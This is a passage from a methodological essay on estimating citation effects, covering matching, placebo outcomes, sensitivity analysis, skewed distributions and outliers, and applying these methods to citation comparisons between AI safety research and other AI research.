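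Experiments give a better idea of a tweet's effect. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* found that, among 1,599 ecology papers, those with more tweets had more citations. For *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues tweeted some papers and left others from the same journal and month as controls. Tweeted papers had 2.6 to 3.9 times as many downloads immediately afterwards, according to Chemistry World. After three years they had 7% more citations in Web of Science and 12% more in Google Scholar, but neither increase was statistically significant, according to the abstract on PREreview, a site for reviewing preprints.

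Two randomised trials of social media promotion also found no gain in citations. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* covered 177 articles. After two years, the promoted articles averaged 5.35 citations and the others 7.09. The published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 4.7 fewer citations for promoted articles to 1.2 more. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 articles, and after a year the median was one citation in both groups.

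A larger trial, which randomised 3,200 articles, points the other way. *Citation Advantage of Promoted Articles in a Cross-Publisher Distribution Platform* (Kudlow, Brown and Eysenbach, 2021) reports that promoting links to articles on other publishers' websites raised citations by 50% after a year. The result calls for some caution because at least one author is affiliated with the company that runs the promotion service.

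None of these trials tested an account like AK's, whose large audience follows it to find new machine learning papers. Sharing by such an account probably brings some citations. But the tweet experiments give little reason to believe that sharing accounts for a gap of 70% or more, and selection seems likely to explain much of the gap.

### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome is one that the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounders can. If the matched groups differ on it, the matching hasn't removed all the confounding.

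Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used one to study whether posting a preprint before reviewing ends improves a paper's chance of acceptance at the ICLR conference. They matched 1,486 papers posted early with 1,486 others on 18 covariates, and the two groups were very well balanced on them. The early papers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted. But they also had 2.13 times as many citations in the three years after they first appeared publicly. The team took this as a sign that the early papers were better in ways the covariates had missed.

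They therefore made "highly cited" their placebo outcome and subtracted one gap from the other:

corrected effect = (gap in acceptance rate) − (gap in share highly cited).

If early papers lead by 10 points on acceptance and by 8 points on the share that are highly cited, the corrected effect is the difference, 2 points. Of the study's nine definitions of "highly cited", seven gave an effect below 4 points, and four gave an effect that was not statistically significant. The two definitions considered strongest in the study, the top quarter and the top tenth after three years, gave effects of −2.6 and 2.2 points.

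The subtraction is valid only if hidden quality shifts both outcomes by the same number of points and early posting doesn't affect later citations. Elazar and colleagues call the second assumption uncheckable, and there is reason to doubt it, because acceptance at a conference may itself bring citations. If early posting helps papers get accepted, some of that benefit will appear in the placebo outcome, and the subtraction will remove a real effect.

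Weissburg and colleagues used the same method with the roles reversed, taking citations as the outcome and review scores as the placebo. Before the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more-cited half and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The corrected estimates were smaller but still positive. However, the correction removes only differences that are reflected in review scores. If timeliness attracts influencers and citations but doesn't raise review scores, the corrected estimates still include its effect.

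When comparing subjects, researchers can use a placebo outcome such as the citations that the authors' earlier papers on other subjects received before the category paper came out. Suppose category papers lead their controls by 10 citations, and the authors' earlier papers already led by 6 over an equal window. The authors' reputation or skill could then explain much of the lead. The test is useless if the groups were matched on the same citations, because they will then agree on them automatically. Researchers could, for example, match on citations up to 2018 and test on those from 2019.

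### How strong would a hidden trait have to be?

Rosenbaum devised a way to calculate how much hidden bias a result can withstand. Two papers with the same covariates may still differ in their odds of belonging to the category because of a trait nobody measured, and gamma (Γ) is the largest ratio between those odds. A Γ of 1 means there is no hidden bias, while a Γ of 2 means one paper in a pair could have had twice the odds of the other.

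Suppose the category paper has more citations in 65 of 100 matched pairs, with no ties. If the subject has no effect and there is no hidden bias, each category paper has a 50% chance of having more citations than its match. In the worst case, the hidden trait also determines which paper gets more citations, and the chance rises to Γ / (1 + Γ).

| Γ | Highest chance of leading a pair | Chance of 65 or more leads in 100 pairs |
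|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.002 |
| 1.25 | 55.6% | 0.035 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.68 |

The result stops being significant at the 5% level when Γ reaches about 1.3. That sounds fragile, but the worst case is extreme, because few traits decide citations so completely. For a trait that multiplies the odds of category membership by up to Λ and the odds of having more citations by up to Δ, the equivalent value is

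Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) / (Λ + Δ).

A trait that doubles both odds gives 5/4, or 1.25, which is too small to explain away the result. A trait that triples both gives 10/6, or 1.67, which is large enough. Researchers can judge which is more plausible by calculating how strongly a measured covariate, such as authors' earlier citations, predicts membership and citations.

With the same 65% share, 1,000 pairs would raise the threshold to about 1.7, but no number of pairs could raise it above 65/35, or about 1.86. A high threshold also does not protect against the opposite mistake of matching on something the category changed.

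### Matching on citation history

When the treatment happens after a paper is published, such as a prize for its author, researchers can match on the citations the paper received beforehand. Farys and Wolbring list four reasons why yearly citations change even without such an event: citations grow in general, databases change their coverage, each paper has its own citation life cycle, and honoured work tends to be highly cited already.

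Suppose an author wins a prize, and one of her papers and two possible controls have these citations.

| | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | First year after | Second year after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prizewinner's paper | 20 | 30 | 45 | 60 | 66 |
| Control A | 21 | 29 | 46 | 55 | 58 |
| Control B | 45 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 10 |

The prizewinner's paper went from about 32 citations a year before the prize to 63 after it. Control A won no prize but rose almost as fast, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute the doubling to the prize. Compared with A, the paper gained 13 citations over the two years. Control B had the same total before the prize, but its citations were falling, so using it would give a gain of 102. Controls therefore have to match the paper's yearly pattern of citations before the prize as well as the total.

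Farys and Wolbring found no citation boost for Nobel laureates in their 2017 paper, but their later paper, *Matthew Effects in Science and the Serial Diffusion of Ideas* (2021), found clear evidence that the prize raises citations to the laureate's work, especially to papers from the five years before the award. The later study used the whole Web of Science from 1900 to 2011 and combined several matching techniques. Papers that the future laureates had cited still gained nothing, so both studies found that the prize sets off no chain reaction.

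This approach is better than matching on authors' traits alone, because a paper's citation history reflects much of its quality and appeal, including what nobody thought to measure. But it requires citations from before the treatment, and there are none when the treatment is a paper's subject, which it has from the day it appears. The influencer study has nearly the same problem, since 95% of the tweets came within a week of the preprint.

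### Checks against a real experiment

The most direct test of matching is to apply it where a randomised trial has already given the answer. *Causal Effects in Non-Experimental Studies*, by Dehejia and Wahba, did this with a US job-training programme from the 1970s that had assigned places at random. In the trial, training raised the yearly earnings of the men they studied by $1,794. Dehejia and Wahba then replaced the trial's control group with men from a national survey. The raw comparison suggested that training had cut earnings by $15,205, because the men in the survey were already much better off. Matching on the propensity score gave a gain of $1,691, close to the trial's result.

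Smith and Todd replied in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* (2005) that this success was fragile. Dehejia and Wahba had needed earnings from two years before the programme, which excluded about 40% of the men in an earlier analysis of the same trial. Smith and Todd compared the trial's controls with the men in the surveys. Neither group had received the training, so a correct method should have found no effect. The estimates were often far from zero when Smith and Todd used other samples from the trial or other covariates in the score. Matching did better when they compared changes in earnings instead of levels, which cancels any fixed difference between the groups.

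Dehejia answered that researchers have to build a new score for each sample and check its balance, and that they shouldn't trust an estimate that is sensitive to small changes in the score. This advice is sensible, but much of the criticism still holds, because a researcher without a trial to check against can't tell whether a stable estimate from a balanced match is correct.

Bornmann and colleagues are more optimistic, citing a 2008 review by Cook, Shadish and Wong as evidence that propensity scores reproduce experimental results. But the review describes three conditions under which experiments and observational studies agree, and one is that researchers know how units entered the treated group. When the treatment is a paper's subject, nobody knows this in detail. A citation study can at least report its result under several defensible sets of covariates, chosen before anyone looks at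 the citations, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the choice.

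## How a few papers can decide a category's average

Most papers have few citations and a handful have thousands, so the average for a hundred papers can depend mainly on the most cited one. This can happen even when a study defines its category well and balances every covariate.

### The shape of citation counts

In *Open Access Meets Discoverability* (2016), Niyazov, Vogel and colleagues compared papers that authors had posted on Academia.edu with papers from similar journals that weren't on the site. The team, most of whom worked for Academia.edu, took citation counts from Google Scholar in 2014, two to five years after the papers were published.

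| Sample | Papers | Lower quartile | Median | Mean | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on Academia.edu | 25,725 | 2 | 5 | 10.19 | 12 | 1,237 |
| On Academia.edu | 5,491 | 3 | 7 | 12.77 | 15 | 721 |

In both samples the mean is about twice the median, so well over half of the papers are below average. About 11% of all the papers had no citations.

Removing the paper with 1,237 citations from the sample of 25,725 papers would lower the mean citation count only from 10.19 to 10.14. But in a category of 100 otherwise similar papers, that paper would raise the mean from about 10 to 22.

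Citation counts are just as uneven within a single journal or conference. *The Journal Impact Factor* (2018) examined four biochemistry journals, from the highly cited *Cell* to the much less cited *FASEB Journal*. In each, 28% to 29% of papers had at least as many citations as the journal's average. *The skewness of computer science* (2009) reports that 67 papers from a database conference had a mean of 10 citations and a median of three. The most cited paper had 102, about 15% of the total. *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions* (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016) reports that the top tenth of papers from 2010 accounted for nearly half of citation impact across all subjects.

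### Why the average settles slowly

A common model for such counts is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. If the bell curve has mean μ and variance σ², then

median = e^μ and mean = e^(μ + σ²/2).

The mean is therefore larger than the median by a factor that depends only on σ². A lognormal distribution with the median and mean of the larger Academia.edu sample has a σ² of about 1.4. Its quartiles would be 2.2 and 11.2, close to the sample's actual 2 and 12. But the chance that any of the 25,725 papers would reach 1,237 citations would be only about one in 20, so the real tail may be somewhat heavier. The sample also mixes fields and years, which could make its tail heavier.

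In a power-law tail, very high counts are more common. Above some threshold *x*₀, the share of papers with more than *x* citations is proportional to

(*x*₀ / *x*)^α,

where α is the tail index. With an α of 1.5, for every 1,000 papers above 100 citations there would be about 354 above 200 and 32 above 1,000. In a lognormal tail, each further doubling of the count removes a larger share of the remaining papers.

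Under the lognormal model, the variance is finite, so four times as many papers halve the standard error of the mean. The error can still be large. If σ² is 1.4, the standard error for 100 papers is about 18% of the mean. *The precision of the arithmetic mean, geometric mean and percentiles* (Thelwall, 2015) cites fits to 20 subjects with σ² between 1.0 and 2.8. At 2.8, the standard error for 100 papers would be 39% of the mean.

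A power law with α below 2 has infinite variance. If α is between 1 and 2, the error in a sample's average shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*^(1 − 1/α) instead of 1/√*n*, so with an α of 1.5 it takes eight times as many papers to halve the error. If α is 1 or less, the mean is also infinite, and the sample's average never settles as papers are added, because eventually one has enough citations to move it again.

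Most estimates for citations fall in the slow range. *Article's Scientific Prestige* (2022) puts the average tail index between 1.43 and 1.88 for papers from 1990 to 2015, with most of its 14 subject groups below 2. However, Thelwall and Wilson (2015), in *Distributions for Cited Articles from Individual Subjects and Years*, found that a lognormal and a modified power law fitted papers from one subject and year better than a pure power law, which was a poor model even in the tail. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) found citations consistent with either a power law or a lognormal. Citation counts are finite, which makes the choice of model less important. Both models imply that the average is unreliable for a category of a few hundred papers.

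### One paper in a hundred

Suppose a category has 99 papers with 10 citations each and one with 5,000. Each of its 100 matched controls has 15. The category's mean is

(99 × 10 + 5,000) / 100 = 59.9,

so the category appears four times as influential as its controls. Without the famous paper, it averages 10 and falls behind.

The standard deviation in the category is 499, so the standard error of its mean is 49.9 and the matched difference of 44.9 isn't statistically significant. Readers who check the margin of error get some warning, but they can't tell from it that the category paper has fewer citations than its control in 99 of the 100 pairs.

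Propensity-score matching can't fix this, because papers with identical covariates can have very different citation counts. The famous paper may have a perfect match with 15 citations. Researchers also can't look for a control with about 5,000 citations, because matching on the outcome would remove the difference they want to measure.

Matching on the type of paper might help, but a large gap would probably remain. For example, if the famous paper introduced a popular dataset, its controls would be other dataset papers, most of which never reach 5,000 citations. Adding more controls doesn't help, because it reduces only the variance that comes from the controls, and in this example all the variance comes from the category.

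Matching can make the problem worse because it often discards papers, and an outlier has more effect on the average of a smaller sample. If researchers match with replacement, a highly cited control can also count more than once. A control with 5,000 citations that appeared in five of 100 pairs would add about 250 citations to the control average.

### Summaries that resist one paper

Several other statistics are much less sensitive to the famous paper, though they describe different things.

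| Summary | Category | Controls | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.9 | 15 | Citations per paper, including rare successes |
| Median | 10 | 15 | The paper in the middle |
| Geometric mean | 10.7 | 15 | A typical paper, on a scale of ratios |
| Trimmed mean, without the top and bottom 5% | 10 | 15 | Papers other than the extremes |
| Average percentile rank among all 200 papers | 25.5 | 74.5 | Position relative to other papers |
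| Share in the top 10% of the 200 | 1% | 19% | Chance of a fairly successful paper |
| Share in the top 1% of the 200 | 1% | 1% | Chance of a very successful paper |
| Share with at least 1,000 citations | 1% | 0% | Chance of a rare hit |

The geometric mean averages logarithms instead of counts. Since zero has no logarithm, researchers usually add 1 to each count and subtract it at the end:

*G* = exp[(1/*n*) × Σᵢ ln(1 + *cᵢ*)] − 1.

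If the famous paper had 50,000 citations instead of 5,000, the category's mean would rise from 59.9 to 509.9, but its geometric mean would rise only from 10.7 to 11.0. The median, trimmed mean and percentile ranks wouldn't change.

Each group's share of top papers depends on the threshold. The top 10% of 200 papers has 20 places. The famous paper takes one, and the 100 controls, all tied at 15 citations, share the other 19. The top 1% has only two places, so each group gets one. In *The Leiden Ranking 2011/2012*, Waltman, Calero-Medina and colleagues (2012) found that the threshold hardly mattered for 500 large universities, whose scores for the top 5%, 10% and 20% were almost perfectly correlated. It can matter in a small category, so researchers should choose it in advance. They should also base it on the whole field, because a threshold based only on the papers in the study can count ordinary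 papers as highly cited.

Precision also matters when choosing a summary statistic. Thelwall drew citation counts from lognormal distributions to simulate pairs of countries with slightly different averages, then checked how often each statistic distinguished the two countries.

| Papers worldwide in the field | Geometric mean | Share in top 50% | Mean | Share in top 10% | Share in top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
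| 5,000 | 44% | 39% | 31% | 22% | 0% |
| 50,000 | 84% | 83% | 79% | 74% | 41% |

Each country had between 5% and 25% of the papers, so even with 50,000 papers worldwide, a country had at most 12,500. The share of papers in the top 1% performed worst because it leaves out almost all of the data.

These results favour the geometric mean when one group's counts are slightly higher than the other's throughout. Thelwall gave every group the same σ, and he notes that the choice of statistic becomes partly conceptual when σ differs. One group can then have the higher geometric mean and the other the higher arithmetic mean. A category that produces more failures and more hits than its controls has a higher σ, and a precise estimate of its typical paper wouldn't reveal the hits.

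### Count models and the problem of zeros

Researchers often turn to regression models designed for counts. A Poisson regression with one predictor has the form

log(expected citations) = *a* + *bT*,

where *T* is 1 for category papers and 0 for controls. The ratio of the two groups' expected citations is e^*b*. In the example, the model estimates this ratio as 59.9 / 15, or 3.99, exactly what the raw means give.

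The basic Poisson model also assumes that the variance equals the mean, but in this category the mean is 59.9 and the variance is about 249,000. The standard formula relies on this assumption and gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.8 to 4.2, which is far too narrow for a result that depends on one paper. Robust standard errors, which estimate the spread from the data, give an interval of roughly 0.8 to 20.

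Negative binomial regression lets the variance exceed the mean, usually as

variance = μ + μ² / θ,

where μ is now the expected count and θ is estimated from the data. This is more realistic, but with category membership as the only predictor, the estimated ratio is still 3.99. With other covariates in the model, the estimate can differ from Poisson's because the negative binomial gives less weight to papers with high expected counts. Thelwall notes that it fits citation data less well than the lognormal, probably because it handles very high counts badly. So neither model is a remedy for outliers. They suit researchers who want a ratio of means and need to adjust for covariates.

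Another common approach is to run an ordinary regression on log(1 + citations), which reduces the influence of highly cited papers. In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) object to reading the result as a percentage difference when some outcomes are zero. Suppose 30 of 100 category papers have no citations and the other 70 have 10 each, while 50 of 100 controls have none and the other 50 have 10 each. The category then averages 7 citations and the controls 5, a difference of 40%.

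| Measure | Apparent lead of the category |
|---|---|
| Ratio of means | 40% |
| log(1 + citations) | 62% |
| log(0.1 + citations) | 152% |
| log(1 + citations / 10) | 15% |

The papers are the same in every row. A rise from zero citations to ten is an infinite percentage increase, but the formula gives it a finite value that depends on the constant and the units. Chen and Roth prove that if the share of zeros differs between the groups, rescaling the outcome can produce an effect of any size. They replicated ten papers that used a similar transformation, all from a leading economics journal. In five of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%.

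This objection applies to field-normalised citation scores, which don't come in natural units as raw counts do. The last row of the table shows the result of dividing every count by a field average of 10 before taking logs.

The problem is small when nearly every paper has many citations, as in the study of PLOS cover papers. It could be serious for patent citations or very recent papers. Niyazov and colleagues' estimates varied widely between models when counts were low. For papers in low-impact journals one year after publication, they estimated that posting on Academia.edu was associated with 135% more citations in a regression on log citations, 39% more in a negative binomial model, and 14% fewer in a model that treats some papers as certain never to be cited. For three-year-old papers in a typical journal, the estimates were much closer, at 51%, 42% and 39% more.

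Chen and Roth also prove that no measure can be all three of an average of effects on individuals, independent of units, and computable from the two groups' outcomes without further assumptions. A ratio of means lacks the first property, because it is the percentage change in an average, not the average of percentage changes. A few very large values can also dominate it. Chen and Roth point out that giving every American $100 would raise average income by about the same percentage as giving Elon Musk $35 billion. Their alternatives include comparing medians, converting outcomes to ranks, or reporting the share of outcomes above several thresholds.

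### Leave-one-out tests and bootstrap intervals

Leave-one-out tests and bootstrap intervals keep the mean but measure how much it depends on particular papers. In a leave-one-out test of *n* matched pairs, researchers remove each pair in turn and recompute the matched difference. If *D* is the difference with all pairs and *dᵢ* is the difference in pair *i*, the result without that pair is

*D*₍₋ᵢ₎ = (*nD* − *dᵢ*) / (*n* − 1).

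In the example, removing any ordinary pair raises the matched difference from 44.9 to 45.4, while removing the famous paper's pair lowers it to (4,490 − 4,985) / 99, or −5.

One article had a similar effect on the University of Göttingen's average. In 2008 George Sheldrick, a crystallographer there, published a history of SHELX, a computer system used in crystallography. The Scientist's *New Impact Factors Yield Surprises* reports that the article includes a sentence essentially instructing readers to cite it. By the end of 2010 the article had over 16,000 citations. Waltman and colleagues found that Göttingen's average field-normalised score was 2.04, about twice the world average, which ranked it second among the 500 universities. Without the article, its score would have been 1.09 and its rank 219th. When universities were ranked by their share of papers in the top 10%, Göttingen was 238th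 even with the article included.

Having many papers therefore only partly protects an average from the effect of a single article, since each of these universities had at least 3,200 papers. The article had an even larger effect on its journal. The International Union of Crystallography's *SHELX makes an impact* (2010) gives the journal's 2009 impact factor as 6,091 citations divided by 122 papers, or 49.9. The Scientist reports that this was more than 20 times the previous year's.

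A leave-one-out test can miss a pair of outliers. If the category had two papers with 5,000 citations and 98 with 10, its mean would be 109.8. Removing either of the top two would leave a mean of 60.4, still four times the controls' average, so the result would look robust. Researchers should therefore also remove the top two, five and ten papers and report how many it takes to reverse the result. They should do the same for the controls, since removing top papers from only one group biases the comparison against it.

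The bootstrap treats the sample as a stand-in for the wider population. Researchers draw 100 pairs at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recompute the matched difference. They do this a thousand times or more. The famous paper may appear in a given redrawn sample once, several times or not at all.

| Copies of the famous paper | Share of samples | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|
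| 0 | 37% | −5 |
| 1 | 37% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 18% | 94.8 |
| 3 | 6% | 144.7 |
| 4 or more | 2% | 194.6 or more |

The middle 95% of results run from −5 to 144.7, and the category trails its controls in more than a third of the samples, so the average establishes little. Waltman and colleagues calculated Göttingen's interval in the same way, and it ran from 1.06 to 3.95. Those are roughly the values we would expect from samples with no copies and three copies of the SHELX article, respectively.

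The bootstrap can't produce a paper with more citations than any in the data, though. If the category has a small chance of producing one with 50,000 citations but hasn't yet, the upper end of the interval will be too low. The interval will also be narrow if the category hasn't produced any highly cited papers yet, even if one is possible.

### Should the outlier stay?

Some outliers are database errors, such as OpenAlex's inflated citation count for one *Nature* article. Others are famous papers that may not belong in the category, as could be argued of papers on learning from human feedback. Researchers should check for both problems first. It is harder to decide how to treat a paper that belongs in the category and really does have 5,000 citations.

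Critics of the average argue that one extremely successful paper is poor evidence of how often the next will be cited. The SHELX article was cited by users of a particular program, and it did not make a new Göttingen paper in history or medicine any more likely to be highly cited. Waltman and colleagues consider it undesirable that a single paper can change the average so much, and they prefer the share of papers in the top 10% by citations. *The normalization of citation counts based on classification systems* (2013) calls the mean unsuitable for skewed data.

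The opposing view is that research has most of its influence through rare successes, so removing them removes most of the influence being measured. Glänzel and Schubert (1988), in *Theoretical and empirical studies of the tails of scientometric distributions*, argued that the tail is particularly significant because it generally contains the most prominent papers. *The extreme upper tail of Japan's citation distribution reveals its research success* (2022) applies this argument to Japan, which scores poorly on standard indicators. Its hypothesis is that Japan produces about as many papers that push the boundaries of knowledge as other advanced countries, but that a large number of little-cited papers hide them; a median would hide them even more.

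*Rank analysis of most cited publications, a new approach for research assessments* (2023) offers a compromise that keeps the top papers but uses their worldwide ranks in their field instead of their citation counts. A category whose best paper ranks third in its field gets the same credit whether that paper has 5,000 citations or 50,000.

Much of the dispute comes down to how likely another hit is. Suppose each new category paper has a probability *p* of getting 5,000 citations and otherwise gets 10, while comparable papers always get 15. The category has the higher expected count if

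10(1 − *p*) + 5,000*p* > 15,

which is true when *p* is above about 0.1%, or one in a thousand. Removing the famous paper amounts to assuming that *p* is zero. Taking the mean at face value amounts to assuming that *p* is exactly 1%. With one hit in 100 papers, the 95% confidence interval for *p* runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%, so the data lean towards the category but leave the question open.

A famous paper is weaker evidence that its category has a high hit rate if the paper is the reason anyone studied the category. If *p*, the chance that any one paper is a hit, were only 0.1%, a given category of 100 papers would have about a 10% chance of containing a hit. But among ten such categories, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one contained a hit, and that category would attract attention. This is another reason to define the category before looking at any citations.

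*Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (Sajindra and Ó Colgáin, 2026) studied publications from Irish institutions and found that researchers with more than one paper in the top 10% of their field in a given year tended to keep producing such papers in later years. This suggests that high citation counts are not all due to luck. But papers in the top 10% are far more common than papers with 5,000 citations, so the pattern may not hold for the latter. It may also be due to the researchers rather than the subjects they study.

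The case for keeping genuine hits seems stronger when the question is about a category's past influence, because the paper did receive its 5,000 citations. It is weaker when a funder wants to know how influential the next ten papers will be. In both cases, readers need the full result as well as the leave-one-out result, which measures how much the average depends on one success.

### Reporting the typical paper, the hits and the total

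Researchers can avoid having to choose one answer by reporting three results. For the central example, they would be as follows.

| Result | Category | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Typical paper (median) | 10 | 15 |
| Papers with at least 1,000 citations | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| 95% interval for the chance of such a paper | 0.03% to 5.4% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Total citations | 5,990 | 1,500 |
| Total without the most cited category paper | 990 | 1,500 |

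The typical category paper clearly does worse, and the category's total is clearly higher because of one paper. It is uncertain whether the two groups differ in their chance of a hit, because their intervals overlap almost completely. A study would need about 4,700 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 1% and 0.5%. That is twice as many papers as the AI Safety Research Tracker labels as safety. A lower threshold for a hit would require fewer papers, but it would also measure a more ordinary kind of success.

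Separate results are just as useful when no single paper stands out. Suppose the citation counts of category papers follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 8 and a σ² of 2.8, while those of controls have a median of 12 and a σ² of 1.0. Both σ² values are within the range that Thelwall cites for real subjects.

| Result | Category | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 8 | 12 |
| Share of pairs in which the group leads | 42% | 58% |
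| Share of papers with over 200 citations | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Mean | 32 | 20 |
| Expected total for 300 papers | 9,700 | 5,900 |

In a large sample from this category, a leave-one-out test would usually show that the lead doesn't depend on any single paper, because it comes from many highly cited ones. If researchers removed every paper with over 200 citations from both groups, the means would be 20 and 19, and most of a real difference would be lost.

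Which group looks better depends on how many papers are considered. A funder who pays for 300 category papers can expect about eight to have over 200 citations, compared with fewer than one among 300 controls. With only three category papers, the chance that even one has that many citations is 8%, and the papers will most likely have fewer citations than their controls.

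## What citation counts show about AI safety and capability research

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a propensity-matched comparison of papers on AI safety with papers on capability research, which aims to make AI systems perform better in general. Existing studies make simpler comparisons, such as between safety articles and all AI articles, or between company papers and university papers. Safety articles have more citations than the average AI article, but this doesn't show that they have more than capability papers.

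### Safety articles and the average AI article

The broadest figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers about 45,000 safety-related articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. These articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. An earlier edition put the averages at 33 and 16.

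ETO chose a very broad definition of safety, trained a classifier to apply it, and warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives. Other definitions give very different totals. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used Semantic Scholar to count nearly 50,000 papers on large language model safety alone, from the two years after ChatGPT's release. *Whose Safety?* (2026) is much stricter and covers only papers accepted at conferences. It reports 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025.

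The comparison group is a bigger problem than the definition, because most of the AI articles in it aren't capability research. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, about 10% of English-language AI articles from 2019 to 2024 apply AI to medicine. A paper that uses a standard image classifier to read X-rays, for example, isn't meant to make AI systems better in general. The comparison group also includes the safety articles themselves, but they are such a small share that removing them would lower the average only from 16 to about 15.8.

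Suppose a fifth of AI articles are capability research and average 40 citations, while the rest average 10. The overall average would then be 16, as in ETO's data. Safety articles, which average 28 citations, would be well above the overall average but well below capability research.

ETO also did not adjust for the age of articles. The number of safety articles published per year grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, with an especially large jump in the last year, so many of them had little time to collect citations. If safety articles are newer on average than other AI articles, adjusting for age would widen their lead. ETO did not control for the authors' standing either, which could move the result in either direction.

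### How much the averages depend on a few papers

Safety's lead of 12 citations per article in ETO's data amounts to 540,000 citations across 45,000 articles. If 108 of those articles, about one in 400, had 5,000 citations each, removing them would lower the safety average to 16 and eliminate its lead. This calculation shows only how few papers could account for the lead, since a fair test would also remove the top articles from the rest of AI research.

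ETO's current almanac, which covers 2019 to 2024, allows a better check. For each country and organisation, it gives the average citation count for all safety articles and for top-cited ones (the most cited 10% from each year). Removing the top-cited articles from the total gives the average for the rest.

| Authors' country or organisation | Safety articles | Average citations | Top-cited articles | Share of citations from top-cited articles | Average without them |
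|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 68% | 17.9 |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 65% | 14.2 |
| Company with the most articles | 363 | 199.5 | 119 | 89% | 33.4 |
| Microsoft | 326 | 99.7 | 86 | 81% | 26.2 |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 | 79% | 23.6 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 | 74% | 28.0 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 | 71% | 21.7 |
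| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 | 70% | 18.5 |

The company with the most articles (Google, in the previous edition) averages almost four times as many citations per article as the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Without the top-cited articles, it averages less than twice as many. A third of its articles are among the top-cited, so its success isn't due to a single paper. But the size of its lead could still depend on very few papers, since four with about 9,200 citations each would be enough to explain its whole lead over Microsoft.

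The order also depends on the measure. Carnegie Mellon's citation average for safety articles is 60% higher than Tsinghua's, but about 25% of Tsinghua's articles are top-cited, compared with 20% of Carnegie Mellon's. So Carnegie Mellon's top-cited articles have more citations on average than Tsinghua's.

A single highly cited article can also skew the average for countries with fewer articles. Australia has the highest average among the ten countries with the most safety articles, at 50.9 citations per article across 1,186 articles. One article with about 3,400 citations would account for its lead over the United States.

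The almanac also allows a slightly closer comparison between safety and autonomy, which includes self-driving cars and systems of several cooperating agents. According to ETO, top-cited autonomy articles with American authors average 143 citations, and those with Chinese authors average 120. The corresponding safety articles, from the same six years, average 235 and 172, which is 64% and 43% more. This comparison removes some differences in age and nationality, but not in the authors' standing, and outliers can still skew the averages. Autonomy is also only one area of AI, and probably not the one people have in mind when they worry about capabilities.

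Comparisons between editions are less informative because ETO changed its data on authors' affiliations and its classification of research fields before the latest update. An organisation's average can therefore change for reasons unrelated to its research.

### Interpretability and other language research

Interpretability is the largest subdomain in the AI Safety Research Tracker. It overlaps with an older line of work in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language. Critics say this work rarely affects how people build models. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tested this criticism with citations and a survey in *From Insights to Actions* (2024). Their category, "interpretability and analysis", covers papers that aim for a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally, including papers unrelated to safety.

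The study started with all papers published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. Of these, 477 were interpretability papers. Adding every paper that cited a conference paper or was cited by one gave a network of 185,384 papers. The labels for the original papers came from the conferences' subject tracks, and a classifier labelled the rest.

Mosbach and colleagues calculated the chance that a randomly chosen interpretability paper had more citations than a randomly chosen paper from another track in the same year, so that a few famous papers wouldn't decide the result. The chance was 57.1% against machine translation papers from 2023. Interpretability ranked above most other tracks on this measure, and in 2023 only the tracks on ethics and on large language models ranked higher.

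This comparison is better controlled than ETO's because the papers come from the same conferences and years, and the measure ignores how far ahead the more-cited paper is. But it doesn't account for the authors' standing or separate the effect of a paper's topic from that of its type, such as a dataset or a new method. It also offers little support for the idea that interpretability has more influence than capability research. The track on large language models is probably the closest of these to capability research, and it ranked above interpretability.

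Most citations of interpretability papers came from other tracks. This is weak evidence of broad influence, because a track usually makes up a small part of a field, so most of the papers that could cite it are outside it. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability didn't stand out from other tracks on this measure. Interpretability papers also often lie on the shortest citation path between two other papers, which is a better sign of wide influence. By that measure, the median interpretability paper was more central than the median paper in any other track except large language models.

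The survey had 138 respondents, 61% of whom didn't work on interpretability. Of that 61%, 60% said that interpretability work had given them research ideas, and 65% said it had changed their view of what models can and can't do. Only nine of the 138 respondents said interpretability work didn't affect their own. Most thought that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible.

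These answers probably make interpretability look somewhat more influential than it is. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and people who cared about the subject had more reason to reply. Respondents who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. Perhaps they know the field better. Mosbach and colleagues also suggest that outsiders may read only the best-known interpretability papers, in which case the two groups were judging different papers.

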